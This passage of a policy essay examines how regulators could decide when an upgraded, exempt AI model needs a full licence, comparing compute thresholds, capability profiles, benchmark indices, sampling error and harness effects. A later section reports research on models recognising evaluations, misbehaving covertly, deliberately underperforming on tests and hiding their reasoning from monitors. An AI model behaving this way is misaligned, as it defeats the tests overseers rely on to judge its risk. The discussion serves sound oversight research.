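Compute may become a better guide to upgrades as developers spend more of it on reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that progress between 2018 and 2023 came mainly from larger pre-training runs, and that leading developers have since turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on their pre-trained models. According to *Predictable GRPO* (2026), reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. For DeepSeek-R1, which had further training stages, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of all compute. Either figure would leave the upgrade below the one-third threshold.

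*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the share will keep rising. It fits a formula to small training runs to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% of all compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those shares equal 25% and 39% of the pre-training compute, and the second is above the Commission's third. An owner who gave a purely pre-trained model the ideal amount of reinforcement learning could therefore reach the trigger. However, these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and a developer can move some way from the ideal share with little loss of quality.

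At a larger scale, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the coding scores of two models rose steadily with spending on reinforcement learning. The larger model went from 58.4 to 72.6 for $2.6 million, and the smaller from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. The cheaper run brought the larger gain, so ranking the two upgrades by compute would have put them in the wrong order. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds the compute for reinforcement learning roughly constant and studies where a developer should spend it. That question would hardly arise if the total alone determined the result.

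A compute count that covers only the training step would miss more than half the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model. Generating the model's attempts accounted for 43.8% of that cost, and grading them accounted for 12.7%.

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time. If so, a compute trigger would mainly detect gains in reliability. Composer 2 is evidence against this view, because training raised both its average score and its best result over several attempts. Epoch AI also holds that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks it could not do before with any amount of inference. When a model can already succeed with enough inference, Epoch AI thinks extra inference is often more efficient than reinforcement learning.

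The first developer to reach a new skill in this way needs a large run, which a trigger could detect. Others can then fine-tune their models on the first model's answers, as the s1 team did, with a tiny fraction of the compute. A compute trigger will therefore detect capability gains by leading developers more reliably than gains by those who copy them.

### Large runs that add little risk

A compute trigger can also end an exemption or start an inquiry over a change that hardly affects risk. Suppose the owner of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples trains it on 100 billion tokens of text in a new language. The run would exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. More people could then use the model, including some who would misuse it, but it would probably not be much better at designing a virus.

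How often this happens depends on the kind of threshold. The same run would not trigger the one-third rule, which requires 5 trillion tokens, far more text than most languages have online. But if tokens were added up across runs, training on ten languages at 500 billion tokens each would trigger it.

*Thomson* (2026) reports the compute used to train models further for legal work, following the Commission's hardware method. Further training of the larger model took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times MIRI's limit. It would stay under the one-third threshold if the original model had used more than about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the smaller model, reinforcement learning raised the score on general legal tasks from about 0.87 to 0.94, while drafting improved early and then lost some of its gain. Flagging such a run might not be a false alarm, because practice in legal reasoning could improve a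 model's reasoning elsewhere. But a regulator looking only at compute could not tell this run from one of the same size that taught a model to break into computer networks.

Safety training uses compute too, so a compute trigger could discourage it. False alarms would do much less harm if crossing the threshold led first to tests rather than straight to a full licence requirement.

### Compute as a first filter

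In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, and capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because it predicts a model's error, which predicts capability, which predicts risk, and each of these links is inexact. But compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it without seeing confidential details of the model.

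A filter can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, but misses are more serious because nobody examines the models it lets through. Heim and Koessler expected post-training to cause few serious misses, because they thought it would improve models steadily but was unlikely to let one skip several generations. They suggested that regulators could allow a roughly tenfold margin for future techniques. They also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% and remeasuring every modified version would be impractical.

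That advice was for thresholds that sort new models. For exempt models, it would produce a trigger that never fires, because their pre-training is already over. Their suggestion to repeat capability tests on improved versions, both periodically and whenever the changes amount to a new family of models, suits exempt models better.

Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which changes some of this advice. They find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and concede that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen the shift towards post-training. They now recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a released model's weights, unless a specific exclusion applies. They would raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

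A trigger for exempt models has to detect change in one model, so it needs a lower threshold and a running total of added compute. A 15% threshold would catch post-training on the scale estimated for DeepSeek-R1 but not the 3.75% reported for R1-Zero. A threshold of about 3% would catch both. It would also catch some harmless fine-tuning, but that is acceptable if crossing the threshold leads only to tests.

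No practical compute threshold would catch s1. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Many of those modifications must have used more than 7 chip-hours, so if the threshold were low enough to catch s1, the authority would have to examine tens of thousands of models. To find gains that take so little compute, the authority would have to test exempt models at regular intervals, regardless of how much compute their owners report.

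## Measuring a gain in capability

To catch upgrades that use as little compute as s1 did, an authority would have to test exempt models and judge whether they have improved too much. A capability trigger needs a fixed baseline, a set of tests, a way to combine their results and a threshold for the gain that ends the exemption.

The owner of an exempt model would have to keep the original weights, and the software that runs them, for as long as the exemption lasts. A record of the original model's scores is not enough because tests go out of date. When an authority replaces them, it has to run the original model on the new tests to get a new baseline.

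### Capability profiles

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, asked when a modified model has changed enough that the AI Act should treat it as new. Like Erben and colleagues, they wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They prefer to compare the model's capability profiles from before and after the change.

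A profile gives the model a level in each of several broad abilities. A companion report for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), starts from a list of 14 and keeps four:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression, in language or another medium
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
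- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Testers can measure all four abilities with ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. To test a model on level-4 reasoning, testers take the questions rated 4 for reasoning and drop any rated above 4 for another ability. Otherwise a model might fail a reasoning question because its language was too hard. The model's level in each ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

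On average across these abilities, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.30, GPT-4o 3.90 and o1 5.33. The companion report also proposes tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level-3 question and one in 100,000 a level-5 question. Checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 volunteers, so researchers would have to extrapolate from easier questions, which makes the link to human performance weakest at the levels advanced models reach.

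### The distance between two profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two main ways to turn a pair of profiles into one number. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes in all the abilities, whether they are rises or falls. The maximum distance is the largest single change.

They prefer L1 because it covers every ability and adds up over successive updates, as long as no update reverses an earlier one. If one update raises reasoning by a level and the next raises search by a level, the L1 distance from the original is 2, while the maximum distance is still 1. With a maximum-distance threshold of 1, an owner could raise all four abilities by 0.9 and keep the exemption, although the L1 distance would be 3.6.

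L1 works less well when some abilities rise and others fall, as in this example:

| Ability | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | +2 |

L1 distance = 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3

The maximum distance and the total gain are both 2. The L1 distance is higher because it also counts the lost level. Counting losses makes sense for Pacchiardi and colleagues, who set out to determine whether a changed model is still the same model, but a licensing authority needs to know whether the model has become more capable. If the owner had compressed the original model and lost a level in each of the first three abilities, the L1 distance would also be 3, and the owner would need a full licence for a weaker product.

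An authority could fix this by adding up only the increases:

Gain = sum of (level after − level before), over the abilities that rose

This gives 2 for the model in the table and 0 for the compressed one. The authority should not subtract losses from gains, which would reduce the first result to 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one, so an owner could offset a large gain in reasoning with little effort by letting another skill get worse.

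Even with this correction, a broad profile can miss a narrow and dangerous gain. Suppose 160 of ADeLe's 16,000 questions dealt with writing malicious software, and fine-tuning raised a model's success on them from 20% to 80%. Its success across the whole collection would rise by only 0.6 of a percentage point, and its four levels would barely change. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that their method would not treat a model as new if it had improved only at a few specific tasks, and they think this is right for the AI Act, which defines general-purpose models by their breadth. But this is a serious gap in a trigger aimed at catastrophic risk. Closing it would require separate thresholds for dangerous skills, just as the Clean Air Act has separate thresholds for each pollutant.

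A profile also leaves out how a model tends to behave. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests might leave all four levels unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies but leave the details to later work. Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability triggers.

### Comparing individual answers

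Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe a method that compares the two versions question by question. It uses Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), a measure that Goel and colleagues published in 2025:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, observed agreement is the share of questions on which both versions choose the same answer. Expected agreement is the share on which two unrelated models with the same accuracy would do so. Suppose each question has four options, the original model gets 60% right and the modified one gets 80% right. Two unrelated models would both be right on 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of the questions. They would both be wrong on 8%, and would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases. Expected agreement is therefore about 51%. If the two versions actually agree on 75% of the questions:

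CAPA = (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A CAPA score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The authority would treat the modified model as new if the score fell below a set threshold.

The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that each model assigns to all the options. This captures more information, but it can give a low score to two identical models, which is a problem for a trigger. For example, if a model gives the right option a probability of 70% and each of the three wrong ones 10% on every question, its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy of itself are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. An authority would therefore have to measure how well the original model agrees with itself before setting a threshold.

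CAPA can detect a narrow change if the authority picks questions from the right field. But the result depends heavily on that choice, and Pacchiardi and colleagues think covering everything a general-purpose model does would take an impractical number of benchmarks. They also prefer profiles because these predict performance on unfamiliar tasks and regulators could reuse the tests that show whether a model is general-purpose. CAPA works best on multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues did not test their extension of it to other formats.

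The bigger drawback for licensing is that CAPA doesn't distinguish improvement from other changes. A model can look very different from the original just because it makes different mistakes, even if it is no better. It can also look almost the same when it has learned to solve the hardest problems but answers everything else as before. CAPA is better suited to checking whether an owner has changed a model without reporting it.

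### One score from many tests

An authority could instead reduce all the results to a single index. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed one for the JRC to help identify the most advanced models. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results that best captures how the models differ. To calculate a model's score, testers write each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by the benchmark's weight, add up the four products and subtract 5.25.

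| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Difficult mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

A model that improves by 10 percentage points on GPQA-diamond gains 0.33 on the index. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, to illustrate a threshold.

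The index accounts for 69% of the variation among the models. The rest includes strengths that some models have and others lack, so an index can hide a narrow gain, just as a profile can. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed little when they added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points to every benchmark result. But a trigger needs more precision than a ranking. With the weights above, errors of that size would typically move a model's index by about 0.26, five times the gap between GPT-4o and the next model on the list.

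DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3. V3 came fifth of the 33 models with a score of 1.83, and R1 came 31st with −2.66. R1 kept using up its token allowance before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their test of R1 was broken and that the table is only illustrative. But a regulator using the same settings would have recorded one of the best-known upgrades of 2025 as a large loss of capability.

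Epoch AI's index can combine results from models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale:

Expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and found that the capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 units a year.

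The formula also shows why raw scores are a poor measure of gains. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a gain of 0.55 units raises a model's score from 50% to 90%. The same gain adds only about 4 points to a score of 95%, and about 7 points to a score of 1%. If an authority set its threshold at 10 points, only the first upgrade would exceed it.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that combines images and text. New data can also shift all the scores, including the baseline's. A trigger should therefore compare two scores from the same calculation, not a new score with one Epoch AI published years earlier.

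Researchers can build the same kind of index for a single field. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts Epoch AI's method to computer science research and gives each model's score with a 90% interval. Similar indices for biology and cyberattacks would suit a licensing authority better than a general index.

### Task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with a more familiar unit. Testers time people on a set of tasks and then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as half the time. Ho and colleagues found that Epoch AI's index predicts METR's results fairly well, with a correlation (R²) of 0.85 between the index and the logarithm of task length. Their formula, in minutes, is:

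Task length ≈ exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

It gives a task length of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which scored 1.60 on the capability index, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which scored 2.65. Each gain of 0.19 units on the index doubles the task length.

Legislators could more easily understand a rule that ended an exemption when a model's task length doubled than a rule based on index units. But METR's tasks come mostly from software work, so testers would learn little from them about a model's capability in biology. Task length also gets more expensive to measure as models improve, because people have to be paid to do longer tasks. To measure a model that can do a week's work, testers need tasks that take people longer than a week.

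### Gains over a baseline and fixed danger levels

All these methods can measure a gain over the original model. An authority could instead set a fixed threshold, such as the ability to substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, and end the exemption of any model that reaches it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks.

The two approaches can give opposite results. The table compares a trigger that requires a gain of 10 percentage points on a test of dangerous biology with one that requires a score of 60%.

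| Model | Before | After | Gain of 10 points | Fixed level of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, large upgrade | 15% | 35% | Exemption ends | Exemption continues |
| Strong model, small upgrade | 56% | 62% | Exemption continues | Exemption ends |
| Model already above the level | 70% | 74% | Exemption continues | No exemption from the start |

A fixed level of capability is more closely tied than a measured gain to the risk the law is meant to control. It needs no frozen baseline, and an owner cannot avoid it by splitting an upgrade into parts. But someone has to decide which level is dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends a margin of safety to allow for the uncertainty. It also recommends judging whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or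 "substantial" by comparing it with a suitable base case. For an exempt model, that could be the original model or what people can do without AI.

The hardest case, in the last row of the table, arises when lawmakers exempt models that are already above the danger level. A fixed threshold cannot trigger a full licence for these models, so only a limit on further gains will restrain their owners. The authority could use a fixed threshold for models that start below it and a limit on gains for those that start above it.

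A rule that expresses the limit as a percentage, such as the 20% in one proposed registry, also has to specify the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the public version of its index, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). That is a gain of 15%. The same gain is 35% or 46% on the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their formula converts it to a more than tenfold increase in task length. The percentages differ because the zero point of each index is arbitrary. Many models score below zero on the index by Hobbhahn and colleagues, so a percentage gain on it has no clear meaning.

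### Sampling error

Even if the owner is honest and the model behaves no differently under test, scores vary by chance. A benchmark contains only some of the questions that testers could have asked, and a model may answer the same question differently on different days. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent runs is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

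For a model that gets half the questions right, this gives:

| Questions in each run | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 2,000 | 3 points |
| 20,000 | 1 point |

Many respected benchmarks are small. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using only 50 tasks from a larger coding benchmark to save money. They recommend averaging three runs of several tests. This reduces the effect of variation in the model's answers, but not the effect of chance in which questions the benchmark includes.

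Suppose the authority uses 200 questions and ends an exemption after a gain of 5 points. A model that has not changed would trip the trigger in about one test out of six. With a threshold of 10 points, the rate falls to about one in 40, but a model that has truly gained 10 points would be missed half the time. Testing each dangerous skill separately adds to the false alarms. If the authority runs ten tests, each with a one-in-40 chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model has more than a one-in-five chance of tripping at least one trigger.

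Testers can reduce the error by giving both versions the same questions. Suppose the modified model gets 25 of the 200 questions right that the original got wrong, and gets 15 wrong that the original got right. The gain is 5 points, and the margin of error is about 6 points instead of 10. That is still too wide to confirm a gain, so testers should run a larger test when a result is near the threshold.

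The law must also specify who bears the burden of proof when tests leave doubt about whether the gain exceeds the threshold. If the authority bears it, the owner benefits from small, imprecise tests, whereas putting it on the owner gives the owner a reason to pay for large ones. For dangerous skills, the burden should probably fall on the owner, who can also run the original model more easily than the authority can.

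### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Differences in test conditions can affect a score far more than chance does. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 100, the model scores the square of one-tenth, or 1%, for that level.

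The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% on the benchmark in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9%, with the same weights, on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, while the software in the adapted setup also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long sessions. The industry calls such software a harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains.

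| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | None given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 100% figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's 70.3% figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

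If GPT-6 Astra were an exempt model and GPT-6.2 Astra its upgrade, the measured gain would be 7.6 points on the standard setup and 0.1 on the adapted one. Neither figure is strong evidence of how much capability the upgrade added. The private set that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models has only 55 games, so some of the 7.6 points could be luck, and the original model's score on the adapted setup left almost no room for improvement.

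Comparing scores from different setups would be worse. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup, and OpenAI then reran it with two extra settings, according to The Decoder. Comparing that 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup, would suggest a gain of 92 points, when the gain on the standard setup was 55. Scores also depend on how much reasoning testers allow. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum.

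OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, while ARC Prize wanted identical conditions for every company. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. An authority needs identical conditions to isolate the effect of retraining, but it also needs to know what the model can do with the software customers will use.

It could get both by running the original weights on the old software and the newest, and the modified weights on the newest. Suppose the original weights score 20% with the old software and 50% with the new, and the modified weights score 60% with the new. The product has gained 40 points, but only 10 of them come from training. Pacchiardi and colleagues would count only the 10, because they do not treat better prompts, tools or surrounding software as changes to the model. A trigger based on danger should count all 40, at least when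 a model runs on its owner's servers, where the owner controls the software.

ARC-AGI-3 also quickly became too easy for the best models. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models are within a percentage point of the maximum. ARC-AGI-3 had met that standard by November, with scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Eight months earlier, the best model had scored 0.50%. Tests of dangerous skills can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark.

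Replacing tests every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, would keep them suited to the leading models, but exempt models may be much weaker. A benchmark on which the leading models score near the maximum may still suit an exempt model from 2024, and a newer benchmark may be so hard that the 2024 model scores zero before and after a large upgrade. The authority would do better to choose tests for each exempt model, starting with ones on which the original version gets about half the questions right and adding harder ones to leave room for improvement.

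## How a capability measurement can be distorted

Even well-chosen tests measure the change in capability accurately only if testers bring out the best performance of both versions of the model. An owner that wants to stay exempt benefits if the original scores high and the retrained version scores low, and the owner can influence both scores.

### Unequal testing

Testers can get very different scores from the same weights. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). An owner could hide a true gain of nine points by testing its original model in the better harness and the retrained model in the standard harness. The owner also decides how much computation the model may use on each question, how many attempts it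 gets and how long staff spend refining the instructions.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's test result as a lower bound, because somebody with better tools or more compute may get more out of the model. A trigger compares two such lower bounds. If the shortfall is the gap between a version's best possible score and the score that testers obtained, then:

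Reported gain = true gain − (shortfall of retrained version − shortfall of original)

Suppose an exemption ends at a gain of 10 points, and a retrained model is truly 15 points better than the original:

| How the owner tests | Original | Retrained | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort on both | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Light effort on both | 41% | 49% | 8 points |
| Full effort on the original, light effort on the retrained version | 50% | 49% | −1 point |

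A rule requiring equal conditions would prevent the manipulation in the third row. The comparison in the second row follows such a rule but still misses the upgrade, because light testing holds back the stronger model more. This can happen in practice. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing only the harness moved one Claude Opus model's score by up to 28 points. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from elaborate harnesses, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

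Other evidence, however, suggests that the choice of harness affects stronger models less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on software-fixing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2% and 77.6%. The narrower range covers fewer harnesses and combines two models, so the comparison is inconclusive.

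The authority should therefore test each version in several harnesses and compare the versions' best scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also recommends using several harnesses when the aim is to judge the underlying model. It measures how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, and finds a reliability of 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on another.

Testers can always improve a model's performance a little more, so there is no clear point at which to stop, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges. The paper discusses requiring more effort than an attacker would make, but describes this as probably too cautious. A trigger needs only a fixed budget of staff time and compute that is the same for both versions of the model and large enough that more effort would barely improve performance.

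The same paper recommends testing a model without the safeguards that suppress its abilities. If the owner of an exempt model teaches it more biology but also trains it to refuse more biology questions, its score on a test of dangerous biology may fall. Someone who stole the weights could easily remove the refusals and would then have the more capable model. The owner should have to supply a version that does not refuse, for testers only.

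### Choosing and moving the baseline

Power companies can use their busiest 24 months as the baseline. The owner of an AI model has a similar choice if the law protects "the model" without specifying a version. A company may sell several versions under one name and keep stronger ones for its own staff, and it would want the strongest to count as the original. If the baseline date falls after the rule is announced, the owner can also rush out an upgrade before that date. Lawmakers can prevent most of this by choosing a baseline date earlier than the announcement and requiring owners to register the exact weights customers were using on that day.

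The choice of baseline also affects measurements of how fast models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main analysis, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. But Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An owner free to choose the method after seeing the data could defend almost any figure in that range.

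An owner that sets its own threshold can also move it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, both changed since the previous report. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but revisions make it harder for outsiders to tell whether its models have become more dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends that everyone agree on thresholds when they design a test, before testing begins. For a legal trigger, they should also agree on the baseline and the statistical method at that stage.

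Resetting the baseline after every update is a bigger problem than choosing a bad starting point. Ten updates that each add 4 points raise a score by 40 points, but none crosses a 10-point threshold. On a test of 200 questions, the authority could not distinguish most of these gains from chance. The Clean Air Act has the same weakness when an owner carries out several genuinely separate projects.

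The authority might also reset the baseline by accident if it replaced a test and ran the new one only on the version currently on sale. The original version should remain the baseline until the owner obtains a full licence.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The owner influences this through training, but neither the owner nor the tester fully controls it.

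*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

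Models also suggest, without being asked, that they may be being tested. Li and colleagues recount that in 2025 Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Later that year, Anthropic reported that the rate at which its Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions had risen from 20% to 80% over the course of training. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

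These figures come from different tests, so they do not give a rate of increase. They probably also understate how often models recognise a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it. Testers may learn less from a model's written reasoning in future. AISI reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

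Experiments provide direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. These experiments concern how a model chooses to behave, whereas a capability trigger depends on how well it can perform. Researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on capability tests, but it is much less clear how often recent models do so unprompted. A model that recognises a test can also score higher, for instance by identifying a published benchmark and finding the answers.

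For a trigger, the main concern is that the retrained model may recognise tests more often than the original and hold back when it does. The reported gain would then be too small, even if both models were tested under identical conditions. Testers can reduce this risk by using tasks taken from real work and by comparing test results with the model's performance for customers. With access to the weights, they can also check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, as researchers have done with open models. None of these checks yet gives an authority a reliable way to correct a score.

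### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning pursuing aims their developer did not intend. In October three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

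This review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the report, but did neither. The reasoning still matters for exempt models. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, each upgrade weakens the case for exempting it, and the owner needs good capability tests to know when that case no longer holds.

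By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also become too easy, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

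METR had much more access for a second review of the August report, which covered automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic stated in the public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a speedup above twofold as plausible.

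Even an honest company can distort a capability measurement by choosing the lower end of an uncertain estimate. Near a threshold, that choice decides whether the model crosses it. The law should require owners to report the whole range of the estimate to the authority, even if they publish less.

### Better tools around unchanged weights

A model's measured ability can also rise when its owner does nothing, because outside developers write new harnesses and customers find better ways to use the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that the same monitoring found differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights anyone can download. If such a model were exempt and somebody released the best harness a year after the regime began, the model would appear to cross a 10-point threshold even though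 its weights hadn't changed.

An owner should not lose its exemption only because someone else's software raised its model's measured capability. The owner could neither foresee nor prevent the gain. Otherwise, a competitor could end a rival's exemption by publishing good software for the rival's model, and owners might respond by making their models harder for outsiders to build on, which would hurt customers. Under the Clean Air Act, too, a plant stays exempt if its emissions rise without any change to the plant.

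Testing both versions in the newest harnesses excludes most of these gains from the comparison, but customers, including dangerous ones, get the full benefit of the tools. If an exempt model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, it makes little practical difference whether its owner or someone else supplied the tools that made this possible.

The rule should therefore exclude outside tools when measuring a model's gain over the baseline. It should count them towards a fixed danger level when the model runs on its owner's servers, because the owner can still monitor use, restrict access or withdraw the model. The owner should get time to take these steps before needing a full licence.

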